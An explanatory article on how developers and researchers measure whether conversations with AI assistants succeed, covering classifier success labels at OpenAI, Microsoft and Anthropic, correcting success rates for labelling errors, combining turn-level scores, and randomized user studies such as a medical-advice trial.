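OpenAI published figures from classifiers that it ran on its own logs in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft did the same in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), as did Anthropic in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026).

| | What the model labels | Evidence that the label works |
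| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Whether the user's next message suggests a good or bad interaction, or neither | Comparison with people on 149 public conversations |
| Microsoft | Whether the assistant completed the user's task fully, partly or not at all | Correlation with thumbs ratings, and a later comparison with people on 300 public conversations |
| Anthropic | Whether Claude succeeded at the task | Comparison with a researcher on a small set of conversations |

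By mid-2025, good interactions with OpenAI's ChatGPT were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio leaves out a third label, "unknown", which Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* describes, so it doesn't mean that 80% of conversations succeeded. A four-to-one ratio could come from a log with 40% good, 10% bad and 50% unknown, or from one with 4% good, 1% bad and 95% unknown. The last reply in a conversation often settles whether the user got what they needed, but it has no follow-up from the user.

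Human annotators barely agreed with each other on this label, with a kappa of only 0.13 according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study. Aggregate results give the label some support. A passage quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than other messages, both with the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

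Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft used one sample of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations from 2024, and another of 100,000 in which the user had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sorted both by work activity. Activities with a higher completion rate also tended to have a higher share of thumbs up, with a correlation above 0.75. This supports using the completion label to compare activities, but it is only weak evidence that the label is accurate for single conversations, because labelling errors can average out within an activity.

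In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) checked the label by hand. Both of them labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. They agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations (kappa 0.25). The model's labels matched those of one of them on 52% (kappa 0.29) and those of the other on 39% (kappa 0.12).

The two annotators disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task. When a user wrote "Hi" and the assistant asked how it could help, one annotator tended to label the task completed and the other not completed. A separate label for conversations with no information need would avoid this. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the classifier largely detected how concrete the task was, and they advise caution in treating its labels as a measure of success.

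Microsoft has continued to use the measure. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use the company's workplace assistant, reports completion rates and cites *Working with AI* for the validation.

Language models can agree closely with people when labelling conversations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, reports a kappa above 0.8 between people and the model for every outcome checked. Those labels included the customer's initial sentiment and urgency, which a reader can usually find in the text more easily than whether a task was completed.

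Appel and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a million API records from software that developers have connected to Claude. All were from one week in November 2025.

| Sample | Labelled successful |
| --- | --- |
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Software development on Claude.ai | 61% |
| Personal life management on Claude.ai | 78% |
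| API records | 49% |

The API figure is not comparable with the others, because each record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If Claude's first attempt to fix a bug fails and the third works, the first record counts as a failure, while a chat containing all three attempts could count as a success. API customers also use Claude more for programming and less for coursework.

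Claude was both the assistant and the judge. A mistaken assumption that every refund claim goes to the airline may lead Claude to address the traveller's letter to the airline and later label the conversation a success. A judge model from a different company might catch some of these errors, though it could also make the same ones.

To check the label, a researcher compared Claude's judgements with their own on a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback. The team used internal and synthetic data to check the label for API records. A simple prompt matched human ratings of success better than a more complex one. The team aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning the label should tend to move in the right direction, and warned against treating any of its measures as exact.

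Some uses of the label require an accurate success rate as well as a correct ranking of tasks. Appel and colleagues used success rates to reduce their estimate of AI's effect on US labour productivity growth from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. The size of that reduction depends on whether the true rate is 67% or 54%.

Users also choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate will overstate what Claude can do across all tasks. A better model might not raise the rate, because people may bring it harder problems.

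A later Anthropic report, with data from spring 2026, adds a classifier for what each conversation produced, such as an explanation or an email draft. The classifier found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations (Cowork is Anthropic's tool for longer tasks). The traveller's letter would count as an output, so this figure does not measure success. The report's main text gives no new success rate.

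According to the same report, chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Such a session contains almost none of the user reactions that some classifiers rely on.

### Judges that know the user

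Even a careful judge may not know what a particular user expects. A short list of gift ideas might please one person and annoy another who wanted prices and links. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters while building a test called PersTurnBench. They used Chinese conversations in which 90 people, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a new skill. The participants had rated each of the 6,474 replies from 1 to 5.

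| Method | Correlation with the user's ratings | F1 for finding dissatisfying replies (out of 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Single prompt | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Best generic judge by correlation | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Reusing the same user's nearest earlier ratings | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

In the last method, a language model first summarised how the user had rated replies in other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The judge scored the new replies using this summary. A program then adjusted the scores to match the distribution of the user's past ratings. For example, if the user had given half of the earlier replies a 5, roughly the top half of the new ones would get a 5.

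Much of the improvement in correlation seems to come from knowing how generously the user rates, since reusing old ratings did nearly as well. But reusing old ratings worked much worse for finding the replies that dissatisfied the user, which is what a developer looking for failures needs.

Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. All of these judges used Qwen3-8B, a small model. With the same kind of history, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, so a stronger model helps somewhat. The judge with the history was also given each conversation only up to the reply in question, which makes its task harder than labelling a finished conversation.

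Few developers have past ratings from each user. Without them, a label for a single conversation is weak evidence of what that user thought, but the average label over many conversations can still be informative if the developer knows the classifier's error rates.

### Correcting a success rate for errors

To measure those error rates, a developer needs a random sample of conversations that people have labelled. The annotators should follow a written definition of success and should not see the model's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination. An invented sample of 500 conversations might look like this:

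| | People: resolved | People: not resolved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier: resolved | 270 | 60 | 330 |
| Classifier: not resolved | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of resolved conversations that the classifier labels resolved, here 270 out of 300, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of unresolved conversations that it labels unresolved, here 140 out of 200, or 0.70. The measured success rate is 66%, while the true rate is 60%, because the classifier labels 60 unresolved conversations as resolved and only 30 resolved conversations as unresolved.

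In general, the observed rate consists of the successes that the classifier recognises and the failures that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Anthropic's 67% can serve as an example, though the error rates here are assumed, because the company established only directional accuracy. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate would be (0.67 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.60, or about 62%. The result depends heavily on the specificity:

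| Assumed specificity (sensitivity 0.90) | Estimated true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 62% |
| 0.60 | 54% |

With a specificity of 0.80, the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. The formula divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. In that case the classifier is equally likely to label a success and a failure as resolved, so its labels carry no information.

A larger log doesn't make up for a small labelled sample. With a million conversations, the sampling error in the observed 67% is about a tenth of a percentage point. But if the specificity of 0.70 was estimated from 200 unresolved conversations, its true value could plausibly be between 0.64 and 0.76. The estimated true rate would then range from 57% to 65%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

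The labelled sample should also come from the same product as the log. Companies often avoid reading their users' chats for privacy reasons, and both OpenAI and Microsoft used WildChat to compare model labels with human labels. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot, and that WildChat contains many automated requests. A classifier could easily have different error rates on ordinary chats than on WildChat.

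Sometimes the sample is deliberately not random. Failures can be rare, so Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels. The raw table then contains far too many apparent failures, and sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from it would be wrong. The solution is to find the share of real successes under each label, and weight it by how common that label is in the full log. Their tables give these shares:

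| Model's label | Completed according to annotator 1 | Completed according to annotator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not completed | 27% | 79% |
| Partly completed | 61% | 80% |
| Completed | 77% | 95% |

The agreement rates they estimate for the full collection imply that the model labelled roughly 82% of conversations completed, 5% partly completed and 13% not completed. For annotator 1, the corrected completion rate is 0.82 × 0.77 + 0.05 × 0.61 + 0.13 × 0.27, or about 70%. The same calculation gives about 92% for annotator 2.

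So the annotators' definition of success changed the result by more than 20 points, and the model's 82% lies between their answers. No formula can determine which answer was right. The correction only estimates how the annotators would have labelled the whole log, so if the traveller's well-written letter would have misled them, the corrected rate will still count it as a success. Their labels can also differ from the true outcomes, which a transcript often doesn't show.

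### Comparing groups

Developers often care less about the exact success rate than about whether one group does better than another. If the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, it makes the gap look smaller but doesn't reverse it:

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 0.90 and 0.70, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

The error rates may well differ, however. In software development, a failed answer often produces an error message that the user pastes into the chat, so the judge can see the failure. Bad advice about a family budget may leave no trace. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 for both kinds of task in Anthropic's data:

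| | Software | Personal tasks | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed success | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Corrected, specificity 0.70 for both | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Corrected, specificity 0.90 for software and 0.50 for personal tasks | 64% | 70% | 6 points |

The observed figures could reflect either a large or a small difference in success. These specificities are invented, and only labelled samples of both kinds of task could show which row is closer to the truth.

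The same problem affects Anthropic's finding about experienced users. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude, again the judge, was about 5 percentage points more likely to rate the longer-standing users' conversations as successful. The gap was about 3 points among users doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points after also allowing for the Claude model, the type of use, the country and other differences.

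Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but gives two other possible explanations. Early adopters may be more technical, and people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

Unequal errors could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose both groups truly succeed 60% of the time and sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If specificity is 0.70 for newer users and 0.60 for experienced ones, the observed rates are 66% and 70%. Specificity could be lower for experienced users if they ask for more specialised work, where a wrong answer is harder to recognise. The controls for task and country would not remove this gap if the two groups write differently about the same task. If instead sensitivity were 0.90 and specificity 0.70 for everyone, an observed gap of 4 points would mean a true gap of nearly 7.

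Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time, which is a better test of learning. Among about 12,000 Bing Copilot users in 2024, the most active had higher completion rates, but they had behaved differently from the start. Individual users' completion rates rose by only 0% to 2%. This makes practice a less likely explanation for differences between users. However, the study covered another product, and its classifier may mostly have detected concrete requests.

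Hiding users' groups from a classifier doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups. If one group writes more vaguely than the other, the classifier can make more mistakes on its messages. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment on how expectations affect users' ratings of AI, argues that its classifier of user messages treats groups equally because it doesn't know which group a user belongs to, but its error rates could still differ in this way.

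A better approach is to check the labels separately for each group. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), an experiment with two chatbot personas, human assistants classified the purpose of 1,600 sessions without knowing the persona or the language model's labels. The model's error rate was 16.3% with one persona and 16.0% with the other. For a success label, similar overall error rates would not be enough, because a classifier could mistake failures for successes in one group and successes for failures in the other at the same rate.

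These checks require larger samples than researchers often collect. A 2026 study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested a classifier that sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Its accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India, but with only about 50 labelled conversations per country, that difference could be due to chance. A developer would need about 350 unresolved conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.60 and 0.70. If 40% of conversations are unresolved, that means labelling nearly 900 per group.

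## Combining turn scores into a conversation score

Developers often have a score for every turn already, from thumbs, paid raters or a model. Calculating a conversation's score from these would avoid labelling whole conversations, which takes many careful readers. This is difficult because one wrong date can make a conversation of mostly good replies fail, and a conversation that starts badly can still end with exactly what the user needed.

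### PARADISE

Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that gave train times, faced this problem in the 1990s. In one comparison of two timetable agents, the agent that checked each detail with the caller succeeded more often, but its calls were about twice as long. The researchers had no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more.

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using users' satisfaction to decide. Their formula subtracts the costs of a conversation from its success:

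Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

- κ (kappa) measures task success. Test users get a set task, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and the researchers compare the details that user and agent exchanged with an answer key. Like annotators' kappa, it corrects for matches that would occur by chance.
- Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, or the number that went on repairing misunderstandings. Σ adds up the weighted costs.
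- N puts measures with different units on one scale: N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation.
- α and wᵢ are weights for success and for each cost. To find them, the researchers ask users how satisfied they were and use linear regression, which picks the weights that best predict those ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data on 16 users, eight for each agent. Regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. They dropped the total number of utterances, which largely duplicated the number of repairs.

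| | Agent A | Agent B | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success (κ) | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.747 | 0.348 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

For agent A, N(κ) is (0.831 − 0.747) / 0.348 = 0.24, and N for repairs is (27.0 − 18.5) / 12.3 = 0.69. Agent A's performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. The same calculation gives +0.44 for agent B.

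Agent B therefore scores higher, although agent A gets more of the details right. This happens because the formula predicts satisfaction, and the imaginary users disliked repairs more than they valued success. A developer who wants to measure resolution should report task success separately, or fit the weights to a checked outcome instead of a satisfaction rating.

Once the weights are known, a developer can predict satisfaction without further surveys. But Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights hold for other agents or tasks. They also applied the same weights to parts of a conversation, such as the few utterances that correct a departure city, but noted that this assumption needed testing. A more basic obstacle for chat assistants is that κ requires an answer key, which most users don't have.

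### Rating each exchange

Later researchers scored conversations exchange by exchange. The best-known measure is Interaction Quality, which Alexander Schmitt, Stefan Ultes and others developed in the early 2010s. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), several experts rate the quality of the conversation at each point, and the score is the median of their ratings. Experts do the rating because interrupting real users after every exchange is impractical. In a study with 38 users, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.66 with the users' own.

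Software can also estimate the ratings. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker used 52 automatically recorded features of calls to a bus information line to sort exchanges into five levels of quality. On average, the software correctly classified 61.6% of the exchanges at each level, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Raters base each Interaction Quality rating on the conversation so far, so the last rating is close to a rating of the whole conversation. This avoids combining turn scores, but it makes rating harder because raters have to keep track of what the user wants. They also agree less when a conversation covers several subjects.

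In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) therefore used a simpler label, Response Quality, for which experts rate each turn independently. They collected 3,129 sessions with Amazon's Alexa in which experts rated the turns and users rated the whole session from 1 to 5. They then trained one model to predict both ratings and learn how much each turn should count.

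| Model | Correlation with users' session ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-designed features of the conversation | 0.60 |
| The same features plus the average predicted turn score | 0.63 |
| Neural network that also reads the text | 0.66 |
| Joint model with learned turn weights | 0.70 |

The margins of error are about 0.05 or 0.06, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The average turn score added little information beyond the other features.

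Bodigutla and colleagues expected users to weigh some turns more heavily than others, and their joint model gave bad turns slightly more weight. In a 12-turn example, the weights ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, compared with 0.083 for equal weights. The weighted average of the predicted turn scores was 2.54, and the plain average was 2.65. The joint model's lead probably comes more from using the text than from the weights.

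Another of their examples shows why matching users' ratings more closely isn't always an improvement. A user tried two restaurants and couldn't book a table at either, and the assistant suggested no alternative. The model predicted a rating of 2.3, but the user gave the session 4 out of 5. The model was wrong about the user's satisfaction, but its low score describes what the user achieved better than the user's rating does.

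### What counts in a turn and in a conversation

A turn and a conversation can also be good for different reasons. In *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2023), crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They rated three replies from each conversation, then the conversation as a whole.

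The rating of a single reply depended mostly on whether the recommendation was relevant. The conversation rating correlated most strongly with whether the recommender had interested the user in a new film (0.62) and whether it had completed the task (0.60). Its correlation with the average rating of the three replies was 0.54.

The reply ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in conversation ratings, task completion alone for 41%, and four judgements about the whole conversation together for 56%. Some of the advantage of the whole-conversation judgements comes from the study's design. The workers were told to base their overall rating on the other judgements, and only three replies were rated in each conversation of 12 or 13 turns.

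Siro and colleagues also found that the last of the three replies was more closely related to the overall rating than the earlier ones. About a tenth of the workers' comments mentioned success at the end, such as a good film after several poor suggestions. Even when the recommender failed to meet the user's need within three exchanges, 61.5% of conversations counted as satisfactory.

Search sessions show a similar recency effect. In a laboratory study of complex searches, people's satisfaction with a session correlated most with their satisfaction with the last query. People often stop searching because they have found what they wanted, so the last query reflects the outcome better than the earlier ones do. This could explain the correlation even if people remembered the earlier queries.

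The study also found that the average or maximum usefulness of the pages people opened predicted their satisfaction with a single query better than the relevance of the top results did. One very good page can meet a need, even if the person opened many poor ones first. One very bad turn in a conversation can leave the need unmet, for example if an assistant deletes the file it was supposed to repair.

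### Mean, minimum or last turn

Suppose raters give the four replies in one conversation 5, 5, 5 and 1, and those in another 3, 3, 4 and 5. The common rules for combining them disagree about which is better:

| Rule | Ends badly (5, 5, 5, 1) | Ends well (3, 3, 4, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Last turn | 1 | 5 |
| Rising weights (1, 2, 3, 4) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
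| Learned weights | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The rising-weights method multiplies the first score by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. In the last row, the score is 0.4 × mean + 0.2 × minimum + 0.4 × last turn. These three weights are invented, but a developer could find suitable ones by regression on a sample of conversations with known outcomes, much as PARADISE does with user satisfaction.

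The mean is the only rule here that gives the higher score to the conversation that ends badly. This is a mistake if the fourth reply told the user to send a refund claim to the wrong company, because the conversation failed despite its higher score. But if the third reply met the need and the user then asked for a joke, a bad joke shouldn't turn the conversation into a failure.

*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these rules on Alexa conversations. An existing model estimated the probability that each turn was defective. The researchers combined these estimates using each rule and compared the results with trained annotators' ratings of whole conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or less counted as bad. They also trained a model directly on the annotators'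 ratings of other conversations.

| Rule | Bad conversations found | F1, 714 conversations | F1, 105 shopping conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 54% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Last turn | 68% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Rising weights | 63% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Bad if either the mean or the last turn is bad | 73% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on whole conversations | 83% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

On the main test set, taking the mean of the turn scores missed nearly half of the bad conversations, and using only the last turn's score did clearly better. On questions about shopping products, which none of the training data covered, the last-turn rule did worst, finding only 23% of the bad conversations. The shopping conversations were longer, averaging 4.8 turns compared with 2.6, and the researchers had separated them using a three-minute time-out. Some probably contained several questions, so the last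 reply is weak evidence about the earlier ones. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to test the last-turn rule before adopting it.

The simple rules were at a disadvantage because they used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, while the trained model could adapt to the data. Comparing the probability that each method ranks a random bad conversation as worse than a random good one avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. For conversations of up to three turns, this probability was 0.76 for the best simple rule and 0.79 for the trained model. For seven turns or more, it was 0.69 for the rule and 0.84 for the model, though only 30 conversations were that long. Turn scores therefore seem to become less useful as conversations get longer, which is a concern for chat assistants.

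Two of the paper's invented examples show why no fixed rule is adequate. In one, a user asks when a package will arrive, then asks what is in it, and finally asks to be notified when it comes. The assistant fails on the second request, and the estimated probabilities of a defect for the three turns are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. The mean is 0.27 and the last value is 0.01, so under either rule the conversation would count as acceptable, although Komma and colleagues consider it defective. It would count as defective under a rule based on the worst turn.

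In the other example, a user asks for the Giants' score and gets the score for New York's football team. The user explains that they meant San Francisco's baseball team, and the assistant gives the right score. The worst-turn rule would fail this conversation because of the first reply, even though the user got what they wanted in the next one.

The annotators' ratings of whole conversations correlated more strongly with whether users completed their goals (0.86) than with how users seemed to feel (0.45). The ratings are therefore a better standard for resolution than a satisfaction survey, although the annotators had to infer the users' goals from the transcripts.

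### Locating the fault

Developers can use turn scores to find which reply to fix, and an assistant can use them to change course before the user gives up. Turn scores also take less work to produce, because a rater can judge one turn without following the whole exchange, and a developer who already has a turn-level model can score a million conversations with little extra effort.

Averaged turn scores can work well for comparing systems. *FACE* (Joko and Hasibi, 2026) splits each reply into single statements, has a language model score each one together with the user's reaction, and averages the scores over a turn or a conversation. On 467 conversations with nine recommender systems, the correlation with human ratings was 0.9 for ranking the systems but 0.5 for scoring individual turns and conversations. Errors that average out across many conversations remain in the score for a single conversation.

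Turn scores are also less useful when people can't agree on them. Bodigutla and colleagues' expert annotators were consistent, with correlations of 0.8 or more. Agreement was far lower on a much harder subject in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested how 25 models respond to simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Three clinicians rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit to send or not. Their kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, barely better than chance. On the final replies in the same conversations, their kappa was 0.64.

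This is weaker evidence against turn ratings than it looks, because the clinicians answered a different kind of question about the final reply. They judged whether it met specific criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line, and didn't rate the whole conversation. The comparison suggests that clinicians agree more on specific questions than on general ones, and they might well agree on specific criteria for earlier replies too.

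Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels are the same. If two clinicians each called 95% of replies safe, they would agree on 90.5% of replies by chance, so agreement on 90.8% would give a kappa of only 0.03. They would still rarely flag the same replies as unsafe, and a developer needs that agreement to locate a fault. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn labels and made no claim about where in a conversation the models went wrong.

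*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for agreement by planting a known flaw. A language model writes two conversations based on the same document and puts a single flaw into one turn of one of them. A judge model then has to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right, which guards against rewarding a judge that picks the better conversation for the wrong reason.

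Some of the seven types of flaw can't be seen in a single turn. For example, a reply can look excellent by itself but contradict an earlier reply or ignore an instruction from three messages before. A turn score can reflect such flaws only if the rater has read the earlier messages, which removes some of the saving from rating turns individually.

The 21 judges differed widely in ability, and the weaker ones tended to label every kind of flaw as evasion. When Tang and colleagues no longer required judges to identify the type of flaw, the ranking of the judges hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97). Judges still had to identify the right turn, so this result doesn't show how often they preferred the right conversation but blamed the wrong reply. In a check of 120 pairs, the researchers found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels.

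The bigger limitation is that a real conversation may not have exactly one flaw. A rater who knew how agency refunds work might give the replies to the traveller with the cancelled flight 4, 2 and 1. The first was reasonable, since the traveller hadn't yet mentioned the agency. The second ignored the agency, and as a result the third contained a letter to the wrong company. The third reply has the lowest score, but the developer needs to fix the second. Taking the mean also penalises the same mistake twice. A rater without that knowledge might give 4, 4 and 5, and no rule for combining those scores would reveal the failure.

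### Choosing a rule for each criterion

A developer can use different rules for helpful content and harm. Rein and colleagues normally gave a model credit only for the content of its final reply, because that is the reply the user ends up with. They also tried giving credit for content from any turn, but harmful content in any turn still counted against the model. In effect, this scores helpful content by the best turn and harm by the worst.

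In a sample of 41 conversations, the change switched the result for 13% of the criteria, almost all from "not met" to "met". Agreement with the clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. But the paper points out that the clinicians had been asked to grade the final reply, so they were bound to agree more with the final-reply rule.

Whether a conversation score credits help given in earlier replies can change the result. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed some of the help that the clinicians specified. In 21% of those with several turns, an earlier reply had offered a route to human help that the final one left out. Someone in acute distress may need to see it again, but for an ordinary information need, a phone number in the first reply is usually still useful after the third because the user can scroll up.

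For the refund conversation, a developer might use these rules:

| Criterion | Which replies count |
| --- | --- |
| Says that the claim goes to the agency | Any reply, unless a later one contradicts it |
| Mentions the 30-day limit | Any reply |
| Gives no advice that could cost the traveller the refund | Every reply |
| Addresses the letter to the right company | The last version of the letter |

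The traveller's conversation fails all four criteria. If the traveller had asked one more question and the assistant had then named the agency, mentioned the limit and corrected the letter, the conversation would fail only the third. The developer could still see from that failure that the earlier advice was dangerous, even though the traveller could now claim in time.

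## Testing outcomes with people and known answers

Raters, users and language models can all approve a letter to the wrong company if they don't know which company handles the refund. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a task whose answer they already know, then checking what each person concluded after using the assistant.

### How such a test works

Researchers give people a task with a checkable answer and randomly assign each person to an assistant or a control group. For each person, they record the final answer, the transcript and the person's own rating.

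To test refund advice, they might give 400 people a booking confirmation and a card statement showing that an online agency took the payment. Each person has to say where to send the claim and by what date. Half use the assistant, and half use whatever they would normally use. Before learning the right answer, everyone says whether they think they have solved the problem. The results might look like this:

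| | Assistant (200 people) | Control (200 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed they had solved the problem | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Gave the right company and deadline | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Believed they had solved it but were wrong | 70 (35%) | 35 (18%) |

The answers show that the assistant didn't help people get the refund right and doubled the number who were wrong without knowing it. A survey alone would put the assistant 20 points ahead.

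Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, or may bring easier problems. The control group should have the usual alternatives, such as a search engine, because almost any assistant would look good compared with no help.

The questions also need testing in advance, because the assistant has little room to help if most people already know the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) first gave 30 two-choice questions to people without an assistant. They got 47% right, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 64%.

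Some researchers also control how often the assistant is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) aimed for a chatbot whose first answers were right half the time. This gives plenty of data on whether people notice errors, but it doesn't show how well they would do with a real assistant that makes fewer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions from 46 physicians, who did not know in advance that the model would be wrong on some questions. As the title indicates, a model can raise people's average score while also leading them into new errors.

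### Medical advice for the public

The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested medical advice in this way with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

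The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. In each, they chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

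The team also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the next step, where 43% of responses overall were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

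The scoring for conditions may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. One match was enough to be correct, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about what to do next allowed only one choice, and the gap there was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had named relevant conditions less often. Participants tended to be more confident when they chose the right next step, but GPT-4o users were about as confident as the control group.

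*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude's answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the library studies, in which patrons could judge the service better than they could judge the facts.

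### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to see at which stage the right answer was lost. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. They did so in about 69% of conversations with participants, and fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one.

Part of the first drop probably comes from what people asked. The researchers had asked the models for conditions directly, while a participant might only ask whether to see a doctor. But people also left out symptoms. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

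Doctors deal with this by asking about symptoms, so patients don't have to know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In a single conversation, one model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

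Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but one user's omission may explain part of the difference. Only the other user mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign.

The second drop came when people had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions as a whole.

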